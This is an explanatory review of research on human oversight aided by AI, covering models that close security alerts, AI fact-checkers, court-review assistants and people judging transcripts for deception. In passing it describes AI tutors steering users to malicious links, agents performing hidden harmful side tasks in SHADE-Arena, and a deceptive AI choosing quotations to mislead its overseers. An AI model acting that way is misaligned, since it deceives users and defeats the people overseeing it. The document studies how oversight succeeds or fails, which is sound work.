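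*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a newer system that removes some of the access problem. Researchers developed this AI assistant while working through the alert queue alongside a centre's analysts. It gathers the context for an alert and presents it in the form an analyst would have produced by hand, which makes it easier to check. The analyst still decides whether to close the alert. The researchers could not run a controlled experiment without disturbing the centre's work, so its effect on missed attacks is unknown.

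This division of labour seems to be typical. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts about language models from cybersecurity forums on Reddit, written up to September 2025. Practitioners mostly described using the models to support their own decisions, less often to sort alerts under human supervision, and only rarely to act alone. They complained about unreliable answers and the time it took to check them. Reddit users are probably keener on new technology than most practitioners, so full automation may have been even rarer elsewhere. Practice may have changed since.

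### When AI closes the alerts

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested what happens when a language model can close alerts by itself. The test used a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with attacks hidden among ordinary activity that resembled them. Software first combined weak signals into alerts. A language model then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it, and closed those it judged benign with a confidence of at least 0.7.

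| | No model | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms reaching analysts per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Precision of the remaining alerts | 57% | 88% | 88% |
| Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | – | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 |
| Detected attacks left with no open alert | – | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms. An analyst would have seen a much shorter and more accurate queue, with no sign that about a third of the detected attacks or more had disappeared from it. (An attack can cause several alerts, so closing one doesn't always hide the attack.)

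Over the day and a half that Canale scored, Gemini 4 removed about 44 false alarms but also closed 12 attack alerts. That would be worthwhile only if missing an attack did less harm than examining four false alarms, which no security team would accept. Attacks are much rarer in a real centre. With the same error rates and one attack alert in 1,000, Gemini 4 would remove about 2,500 false alarms for each attack alert it closed, but it would still close more than a third of the attack alerts.

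Junior analysts may not do much better than the model. The unguided analysts in Eindhoven missed 34% of the alerts that deserved escalation, and in a separate test Gemini 4 closed 36% of the alerts that showed an attack. The two tests are too different for a proper comparison. But putting a model in front of analysts is risky even if it is as good as they are, because an attack alert is escalated only if both judge it correctly. If they made independent errors at these rates, only about 42% of attack alerts would be escalated. A model that can only close alerts can't make up for this by finding attacks that the detectors missed.

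Other tests of AI investigators have produced very different error rates. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that could search recorded network activity before deciding on each of 1,247 alerts. Five common agent designs each missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless, although it only meant that one particular search had found nothing. When searches for surrounding activity came back empty, agents using four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one version, the agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones.

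Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, nearly all of them correctly. The improvement may not carry over to other attacks. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so success depended mostly on how a system treated those errors. The researchers also designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts.

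The investigating agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) missed 14 of 475 real attacks and dismissed 73% of 319 false alarms. Canale's models dismissed a larger share of false alarms but missed far more attacks. The error rate of automatic closing therefore depends on the attacks, the evidence the AI can reach and how much proof it needs before it dismisses an alert.

Training can set that standard of proof too low. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm, 0 for sending a false alarm to an analyst, −1 for closing an attack and 0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst. If *p* is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it on earns 0.5*p*. The model therefore earns more by closing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack. Before this training, it wrongly closed 36% of alerts from attack types it had not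 seen, and afterwards it closed between 43% and 86% of them in six runs. Canale suspects that the reward caused this but could not test it directly.

### Closing alerts or ranking them

Ndichu and colleagues distinguish filtering, which removes alerts before an analyst sees them, from prioritising, which ranks the remaining alerts. Ranking keeps every alert available, but an analyst who has time for 50 alerts will not read the 51st, so ranking also closes alerts in practice when time is limited.

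The quality of the ranking can then matter more than how many attacks a detector can find. In Canale's simulation, simple pattern-matching rules detected 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When Canale allowed only the ten highest-ranked false alarms a day, the rules found no attacks. A method that combined signals about linked people, devices and services found 71% within the same limit. Ranking is harder at larger scale. With ten times as many people and ten times as much traffic, one of the better methods found 32% of attacks within the limit, down from 62%.

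Ranking alerts still has advantages over closing them automatically. Analysts can read further down the list on a quiet day, and the centre can hire more analysts if too much goes unread, whereas alerts closed by a model are no longer there to read. A ranking also keeps the differences between scores that a threshold discards. However, analysts may treat a low rank as a pass verdict, as some radiologists may have done with the "normal" tag on mammograms. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents said they processed alerts according to the tool's severity rating.

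The two can also work together. Canale recommends a system in which software gives every alert a risk score and sends the riskiest straight to analysts. The model may close the others only if it is at least 90% confident that they are benign. In three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Gemini 4 closed none of the other 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

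The limits on the model don't fully explain the good results. Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open, because the better detection method had spread the evidence over several alerts. In three new periods, the model's closures hid 4 of the 23 attacks whose visibility depended on its decision. The simulation also had complete records of every system's activity, which real centres seldom have, and no human analysts who might overlook the alerts that reached them.

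A centre that lets AI close alerts needs a way to find attacks the AI has missed. Rereading a random sample of closed alerts is slow. If one in 10,000 is a real attack, an analyst who rereads 100 a day will find one about every 100 days. Replaying recorded attacks through the detectors, as the Eindhoven researchers did, is much faster, but it tests only the kinds of threat that someone thought to include. The fictional weapons added to airport X-rays have the same limitation.

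## Fact-checking AI answers: evidence alone or evidence with a judgement

Chatbots sometimes give false answers, so companies pay people to check samples of chatbot answers to measure and correct the problem. An AI system can help by searching the web, quoting relevant pages and giving a verdict on each statement. Researchers can show people the quotations, the verdicts or both, and see what difference it makes.

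The most detailed comparison is *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study by Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini (then called Bard) gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated the majority rating as correct.

### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

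The study's AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded outputs in the wrong format, and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that gave this verdict. For example, if 24 of 40 remaining outputs rate a sentence "accurate", the verdict is "accurate" with 60% confidence.

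The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowd workers without help were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when several workers' answers were combined by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the checker only 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore sent only those sentences to people and accepted the checker's verdict on the rest. This combination was right on 89.3% of sentences, more than either achieved alone.

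Routing of this kind works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, and if people do better than the AI on the items it is unsure about. These conditions often don't hold for other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, routing by confidence gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried 260 set-ups on safety-related questions. Even with the best routing rule for each set-up, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or the AI, whichever was better. The DeepMind result may also be slightly too high, since Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

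Even successful routing leaves many errors uncorrected. In the DeepMind figures, the checker was wrong on about 236 sentences, and about 125 of those were among the 1,638 it was confident about. More than half of its errors therefore never reached a person. For the confident sentences, the checker was a verdict aid whose verdicts took effect automatically, so better human review of the other 280 sentences could not correct those mistakes. For this reason, Shi and colleagues recommend testing new kinds of assistance on confidently wrong answers.

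### Ten groups of raters

Jain and colleagues then tested what to show people who judge the uncertain sentences. They divided crowd workers into ten separate groups of about 72 people. Everyone could search the web, and nine of the groups also saw some of the checker's output:

- One group saw its search queries and the results.
- One saw the search results and the quotations that the checker had selected as evidence.
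- Six saw different combinations of its evidence with reasoning, its judgements and its confidence. These ranged from a bare verdict to the checker's full output.
- One saw two opposed outputs, the first arguing that the sentence was accurate and the second that it was inaccurate.

Only search results with selected evidence raised accuracy significantly, from 67.3% without help to 73.3%. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the two opposed arguments. A caption in the paper gives the unaided figure as 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3% several times, and the separate results for right and wrong verdicts average to about the same.

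The checker's selection of quotations therefore seems to have been more useful than the search. Raters who saw only the search results took the longest, presumably because they had to find the relevant passages themselves. Every kind of help, including the selected quotations, made raters slower than working alone.

The advantage of evidence over the other displays is less certain. Evidence did significantly better than the opposed arguments and the verdict with a confidence figure, but not significantly better than the other six displays. Jain and colleagues also compared nine displays with one unaided group. Even if none of the displays had any effect, at least one comparison would have up to about a one in five chance of showing a difference this significant. When they repeated the evidence display with 264 people, accuracy was similar, at 75.1%, but the repeat had no unaided group for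 comparison.

### Right verdicts and wrong verdicts

The displays differed more clearly when Jain and colleagues analysed sentences with right and wrong checker verdicts separately. Raters in the evidence group never saw the verdict, but whether it was right still indicates whether the checker had interpreted the sentence and its sources correctly.

| Raters saw | All 280 sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
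|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure follows from the other two in its row and the checker's accuracy of 60.5%.)

Evidence alone helped people when the checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and judgements helped more when the checker was right, but made people less accurate than chance when it was wrong, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. Labels on the display warned that each verdict could be incorrect, but they evidently did not prevent this. Similarly, in the icing experiment, the command display harmed performance more when it was wrong than the display that left the response to the pilot.

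The display with judgements added 14.7 points when the checker was right and took away about 16.5 when it was wrong. Under the break-even formula, the checker therefore had to be right on more than about 53% of sentences for this display to help overall. It was right on 60.5%, which explains the small and statistically insignificant gain. The evidence display has no such threshold on these figures, because it took away no points when the checker was wrong.

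A verdict seems to do the most harm when it is shown with information that makes it more convincing. When the checker was wrong, raters were significantly less accurate than without help if they saw a verdict with its confidence, or a verdict with evidence and reasoning. Accuracy was also lower with a verdict alone and with evidence and reasoning alone, but these differences were not statistically significant. Readers who see a verdict with reasoning and quotations that appear to support it may feel that the checking is already done.

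"Wrong" here describes the checker's final verdict. The checker may have quoted the right passage and then misread it, so a person who saw only the passage had good material to work with. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their result doesn't show that people can cope with bad evidence, such as a quotation from an unreliable website or one that leaves out an important qualification. A deceptive AI could choose quotations to mislead its overseers, and an evidence display would show them those quotations.

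The opposed arguments neither helped nor hurt on either kind of sentence. Raters may have ignored them, because this display had twice as much text as the next longest one. The checker also had no training in arguing for both sides. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which reports an earlier experiment with 80 crowd workers, found that people relied too much on wrong AI explanations. Showing them an explanation for each side reduced this overreliance, but was not significantly better than showing them search results.

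### When a judgement would be the better aid

Jain and colleagues selected the 280 sentences in the DeepMind experiment because the checker's answers were close to evenly split, so its verdicts were little better than guesses. Its verdicts would mislead people less often on sentences that were easier for it to check.

In the table, judgements added 6.7 points when the checker was right and subtracted about 19 when it was wrong. Roughly estimated, they improve on evidence alone if the checker is right more than about 74% of the time. The checker exceeded that level on the full set, where it was right 87.7% of the time.

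But an organisation also has to ask whether the person is still improving on the checker. If the checker is right on a share *p* of sentences, a rater who sees its judgements is right on

0.86*p* + 0.45(1 − *p*).

This is higher than *p* only while *p* is below about 76%. If the rates in the table held for all sentences, showing the judgement to a person would be the best option only when *p* was between 74% and 76%. Below 74%, the person would do better with evidence alone, and above 76%, the checker would do better without the person.

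The rates would change somewhat, since some sentences the checker is confident about are probably easier for people too. But a test by Jain and colleagues fits the calculation. They gave people evidence on the least certain sentences and fuller output on somewhat more certain ones, and left the rest to the checker. This was no more accurate than using a single display, probably because the checker already outperformed people with any kind of help once its confidence was high. The calculation doesn't apply to an organisation that needs a person to decide every case, for example because the law requires it. Its staff would also have to decide the cases where the AI is confident, and they might do better on those if they saw its judgements.

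A more accurate checker wouldn't necessarily make more useful judgements on the sentences it sends to people. The checker in this study is several generations old, and a current one would make fewer mistakes overall. But if its confidence is well calibrated, a verdict with 60% confidence is right about 60% of the time, however good the checker is on other sentences. It would send people fewer sentences, but it would still be nearly guessing on those.

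### How practice changed the value of the aid

For the sentences the checker was uncertain about, Jain and colleagues took the majority vote of raters who saw evidence, which was right 84.5% of the time. Combining these votes with the checker's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, compared with 89.3% when people judged the uncertain sentences without help and 87.7% for the checker alone. About three-quarters of the remaining errors were confident verdicts that nobody had reviewed.

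The evidence may not account for all of the last two points. The unaided ratings came from the first wave of the study, whereas the people who saw evidence could have taken part in earlier waves and had more practice. In a third wave, unaided raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1% in the first. Sending the uncertain sentences to these raters gave a combined accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 90.5% when raters saw evidence.

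On the uncertain sentences, the practised raters were right 74.1% of the time without help. Evidence alone no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy. Showing the checker's full output, including its judgements and confidence, reduced their accuracy to 70.0%, but the same output without the confidence figure had no significant effect.

The break-even formula suggests why an aid can become harmful as people improve. A skilled rater makes fewer mistakes that a right verdict could correct and gives more correct answers that a wrong verdict could overturn. Suppose practice raises unaided accuracy by seven points on both kinds of sentence, but people who see the judgements are no more accurate than before. The gain from a right verdict would fall from 14.7 to 7.7 points, and the loss from a wrong one would rise from 16.5 to 23.5. The checker would then have to be right about 75%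 of the time to break even, up from 53%. At its actual 60.5%, the display would lower accuracy by four to five points, close to the loss Jain and colleagues observed with the full output.

They attribute the improvement in unaided accuracy to practice, including practice on other teams' fact-checking tasks, though weaker raters may also have left the pool. Either way, an aid that helps new staff in a trial could do harm a few months later. An organisation could detect this by regularly giving some reviewers a sample of items without the aid and comparing the results.

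Higher pay did not have the same effect as practice. In another part of the study, Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Without AI output, these raters did somewhat better on the sentences the checker got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%). But the bonus did not stop raters who saw the reasoning and judgements from following the checker's mistakes. With the bonus, evidence also no longer raised accuracy significantly. Skilled or highly motivated people may find the relevant sources themselves.

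### Passages compared with explanations

An independent experiment supports the DeepMind finding. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check details, such as a study's location and findings, that an AI had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. The researchers had instructed the AI to produce plausible errors, so about 30% of its answers were wrong.

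One group checked the answers against the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that ordinary search software ranked as closest in wording to the answer. A third saw an AI explanation of why the answer was right, or occasionally why it was wrong, and could not open the article.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
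| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |

(The two acceptance rates follow from the published accuracy and overall acceptance, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.)

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, and the explanation was fastest. But people who saw the explanation missed about three times as many errors as those who saw the paragraphs. They made up for most of this by accepting nearly every right answer. The paragraphs are clearly better if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it would in a medical database.

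People would have made more correct judgements with the explanation than with the paragraphs if more than about 74% of the answers had been right. This matches the DeepMind estimate for adding judgements to evidence, but probably by coincidence, since the tasks and displays were very different.

Irons and colleagues tested explanations under particularly hard conditions. They told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, whereas a real checker would try to find the errors. People also saw the explanation instead of the article, so they had nothing to compare it with. The experiment shows what can happen when a checker approves another AI's mistake and the reviewer sees only the checker's reasons. It is weaker evidence about a competent checker whose sources the reviewer can read.

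For lists and summaries, which require information from several parts of the article, people who read the whole article were the most accurate, but their lead over those who saw the paragraphs was not statistically significant. People who saw the paragraphs also accepted fewer of these answers than the other groups did, perhaps because three paragraphs could not confirm them. An evidence display can therefore cause under-reliance if it leaves out relevant evidence.

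### Evidence with a verdict always on the screen

*Show me the evidence*, a January 2026 study by Greta Warren and colleagues, examined a display closer to those of many commercial chatbots. It showed 208 people a claim, an AI verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. They could also open two documents the AI had used. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw neither. Participants judged eight claims, four of them with a wrong verdict, and decided each time whether to use the verdict or do more research.

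In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), people used correct verdicts 73% of the time and wrong verdicts 36% of the time. The rate for wrong verdicts was 32% with an explanation of certainty, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 36% with neither. Sun tested these three rates directly and found no significant difference.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helps people assess an AI's output, and that explanations which refer to the evidence need not cause over-reliance. Their experiment supports the second point better than the first, because everyone could open the documents and there was no comparison group without them. Everyone also saw a verdict, so the study can't test DeepMind's main finding that people do better with evidence when the verdict is hidden. Participants could always choose "do more research", so a person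 who rejected a correct verdict had not necessarily made a mistake.

The results still show that people can accept a wrong verdict even when contrary evidence is one click away. For example, the AI judged the claim "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics" to be "true" with 73% certainty. According to the materials Sun reprints, the first document stated that not all tea bags contain plastic. Across the four claims the AI got wrong, people accepted its verdict in more than a third of cases.

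The certainty figure also influenced participants, who used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that both kinds of verdict were wrong equally often, so the figure was no guide to which ones to trust. Participants had no way of knowing this, and the figure would be useful if it came from a well-calibrated system. But reviewers are likely to use a confidence figure even when it is uninformative.

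Placing the documents inside the task got people to read them. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to outside websites, between 10% and 28% of people clicked the links. But explanations reduced this reading. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. The explanations quoted the documents, so people who saw them may have learned enough from those quotations, but they were then relying on the AI to choose them.

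The wording of the question may also affect how much attention people pay to the evidence. In a pilot, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true or false, and participants concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, so they instead asked whether participants would use its verdict, and added a time limit. In two further trial sessions, people paid more attention to the AI. The pilot had only five participants, and the time limit may have contributed to the change, but the results suggest that a reviewer asked "Is this true?" will examine the evidence more than one asked "Do you accept the AI's verdict?"

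## Court judgments and mixed questions: when showing an answer helps

When a company sues someone over an unpaid debt and the person never responds, the court can rule for the company by default. Nobody argues the other side, so the court's staff have to find any defects in the claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant that gives a verdict on each legal requirement. People who saw its verdicts worked faster and made far fewer mistakes than people who did not.

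### Checking debt claims

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments on debts. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each, although a case file averages 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues had law students re-examine 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. A major defect, such as a claim filed too late, should have prevented any judgment in 4% of the cases. The amount should have been lower in 10%, and 32% needed corrections before judgment.

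The companies in these cases had bought the debts from the original lenders. The researchers and court staff defined seven requirements for a valid claim. For example, the file must prove when the debtor last paid, how much they owed when the lender wrote off the debt, and who has owned the debt since.

For each requirement, the assistant retrieves the relevant pages, and a language model (GPT-4.1) picks out quotations and tables. Software discards any that it can't find in the original file. The model then labels the requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and explains why, with links to the quoted pages. This makes the assistant a verdict aid that also displays evidence.

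In the experiment, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Worledge and colleagues randomly chose which students had the assistant. Both groups worked through the same checklist, and the analysis compared 204 case reviews from each group.

| Requirement | Accuracy without assistant | Accuracy with assistant | Assistant alone | Defects caught without assistant | Defects caught with assistant |
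|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and claim filed in time | 78% | 88% | 87% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Balance when written off | 86% | 95% | 94% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Chain of ownership | 88% | 93% | 92% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | no defects | no defects |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | no defects | no defects |
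| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

(The numbers of defects caught follow from the published rates.)

Students with the assistant were right on 94% of requirements on average, compared with 88% without it. They took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. The accuracy gains on the first three requirements in the table were statistically significant.

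Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that students without the assistant wrongly marked 145 requirements as unmet and missed 22 of the 89 defects, while students with the assistant wrongly marked 77 and missed 14. Six of the eight extra defects they caught concerned a single requirement, that the amount requested match the complaint.

The court has the opposite problem. It rejected none of 92 sampled requests, although six had a defect that should have prevented judgment. The evidence is therefore thinnest on catching more defects, which is what the court most needs. However, the unaided students were much stricter than the court and had more time, so the assistant may have more room to help the court.

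Students with the assistant accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. But they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and its correct recommendations helped more than its wrong ones hurt. They made about 91 errors, while the assistant alone would have made roughly 104, so they must have fixed about a dozen more errors than they introduced. The difference between the two totals was not statistically significant.

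### Why the recommendations did little harm

The students' assistant was right on about 93% of requirements, while the AI in the ten-display fact-checking experiment, where verdicts misled people, was right on only 60.5% of sentences. The students therefore saw fewer wrong recommendations that could mislead them.

The recommendations were also quick to check. Finding the date of the last payment in a long file takes time, but confirming a quoted date on a linked page takes seconds. Readers saved the most time on requirements that involve searching several pages for a specific fact. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How much they over-relied on it depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were and how much money was at stake, so people seem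 to check an aid when checking is worth the effort.

How people use a verdict also depends on what is shown with it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources were associated with less over-reliance. But fact-checkers who saw quotations along with the AI's reasoning and judgements still followed its mistakes. Quotations may help more in debt cases, where the question is often just whether the file contains a certain fact. They are better at showing that a document is in the file than that it is missing, so a reviewer who wants to confirm "Not Satisfied" may have to search the whole file.

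Worledge and colleagues had no group that saw the quotations without the recommendations, so the quotations may account for much of the benefit. They cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

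Showing an answer can fail to improve decisions when the aid is less accurate than the person and nobody can check its answer. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial of about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In roughly half, the judge saw a recommendation, based mainly on the person's criminal record, to require cash bail or release the person without it. The judge could check the record but not whether the person would go on to offend. The recommendations raised the judge's agreement with the tool from 70% of cases to 76% but did not make the decisions more accurate. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, mostly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have offended.

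### Labels and highlighted words on hotel reviews

Verdicts can also help more when people are poor at the task. An older study, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), compared verdicts directly with highlights. People recruited online tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from ones that paid writers had invented. Each of the nine main groups had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. A simple program that weighs the words in a review was right 87% of the time.

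People without help were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Highlighting the ten words that most affected the program's prediction raised accuracy only slightly. Showing the program's label, "genuine" or "deceptive", raised it to 61.9%. Accuracy reached 72.5% with the label and shaded highlights, and 74.6% with the label and a statement that the program was about 87% accurate.

The highlights probably failed because readers didn't know how to interpret them. The program had learned, for example, that "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review, since people who make up a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. A reader who sees the word highlighted has no reason to think of this. A radiologist who sees a box on an X-ray can judge what is inside it because they know what a tumour looks like.

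In a follow-up, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) first trained people with guidelines and examples. Highlights in a single colour still gave no significant benefit. When green marked words typical of genuine reviews and red marked words typical of fake ones, accuracy rose from about 60% to about 70%, and adding the label brought no further significant gain. But two-colour highlights are close to a verdict, because a reader can see which colour dominates.

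Showing verdicts clearly improved accuracy in the first experiment, but almost all of the improvement came from people agreeing with a program that was usually right. They did little to correct its mistakes. People who saw the verdict with shaded highlights followed it 78.7% of the time. Had they followed it equally often whether it was right or wrong, they would have judged 71.2% of reviews correctly, close to the observed 72.5%. The published figures imply that they followed about 79% of the right verdicts and 74% of the wrong ones.

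People also responded to cues that carried no information about the review. They followed the label more often when random words were highlighted, and when a statement said the program was only 50% accurate than when there was no statement. The accuracy statement's effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that the program was "correct 5 out of 10 times", so frequencies may show reviewers how reliable an aid is better than percentages do.

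### Two suggested answers to hard questions

The tasks so far are narrow, but an overseer has to judge many kinds of material. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used 1,886 questions that tested expert knowledge, factual research, reading long texts and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini, a small model since overtaken by newer ones, answered each question 20 times. The researchers also collected answers from 420 people who were not experts in the subjects.

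On the 952 questions in the main test, the model's most common answer was right 69% of the time, and the people's majority vote was right 50% of the time. Both were wrong on 22%. The majority vote was right and the model wrong on only 85 questions (8.9%), so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could add at most 8.9 percentage points to the model's accuracy.

The researchers then tested two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident. One group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For another group, the model split each question into parts, and people answered the parts where its confidence was low. The model then combined the results into a final answer.

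| | All 122 questions | Model right (46) | Model wrong (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

People who saw two suggestions were right slightly more often than the model alone (37.7%), though a difference of 0.6 points on 122 questions means little. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The suggestions helped groups less than individuals. Majority votes were right 35.2% of the time without the suggestions and 38.5% with them.

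The researchers interpret the uneven gains as over-reliance. When the model was wrong, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time and were then right in only 22% of cases, presumably when they chose the second suggestion and it was correct. But on average they did no worse on these questions than people without help, so this is not over-reliance in the strict sense. The suggestions did mislead people on some questions. On 15 of the 191 questions in the full low-confidence set, both suggestions were wrong, and most people who saw them answered wrongly while most people without help answered correctly.

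Again, the effort of checking seems to explain much of the pattern. Suggestions helped when they gave people something specific to look for in a long text. They were harmful on tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, where accepting an answer saved a lot of work.

### Detecting deception

In the deception questions, people read a transcript and decided whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In Hidden Agenda, a tutor may be trying to get a student to click a suspicious link or reveal an email address. In Web of Lies, an assistant may be arguing for false answers. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent may be carrying out a harmful side task during routine office work.

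| | People's majority vote | GPT-5-mini | Share of transcripts that were deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 83% | 82% | 64% |
| Web of Lies | 73% | 82% | 67% |
| SHADE-Arena | 42% | 58% | 67% |

(The accuracy figures are for the test questions, and the last column is for all transcripts.)

Labeling every SHADE-Arena transcript suspicious would have been correct about two-thirds of the time, more often than either the people or the model were. The model's confidence did not help identify which of these transcripts needed human review.

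Still, people and the model made different mistakes. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation that the model missed, such as steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model noticed links disguised as educational material. Deception questions made up a fifth of the main test but a third of the 85 questions that only people got right.

Splitting questions into parts failed on all 17 deception questions in the low-confidence test, while the unaided majority got nine right. The model had divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about it. It turned one transcript, in which a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, into ten questions about gardening. None of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to report it.

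The method did better on questions made up of separate facts to look up, raising the majority's score from 9 to 11 out of 20. It also raised the score on long stories from 6 to 10 out of 16, but the model answered nearly all of those parts itself. For deception, the researchers suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, but they have not tested this.

### Agreeing with an aid and correcting it

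Higher accuracy does not necessarily mean better oversight. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. In the comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. People improved most where the AI was stronger than they were, as one would expect if much of the benefit comes from agreeing with it.

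*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier meta-analysis, found that combining people with AI improved performance where people were stronger and reduced it where the AI was stronger. This appears to suggest the opposite, but the meta-analysis compared each combination with whichever of the two performed better alone. A weak reviewer can therefore improve a great deal with a strong AI's help and still make worse decisions than the AI would have made alone.

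Suppose an aid is right on a share *p* of items. If a reviewer is right on a share *a* of the items where the aid is right, and corrects a share *c* of its errors, their accuracy is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

If an aid is right 93% of the time, a reviewer who accepts all its answers has an *a* of 1 and a *c* of 0, and is also right on 93% of items. A second reviewer, who corrects 60% of the aid's errors but wrongly overrules 5% of its right answers, is right on 92.6%. The first reviewer has higher overall accuracy but adds nothing to the aid. The second is much more useful if the aid's errors include passing dangerous items.

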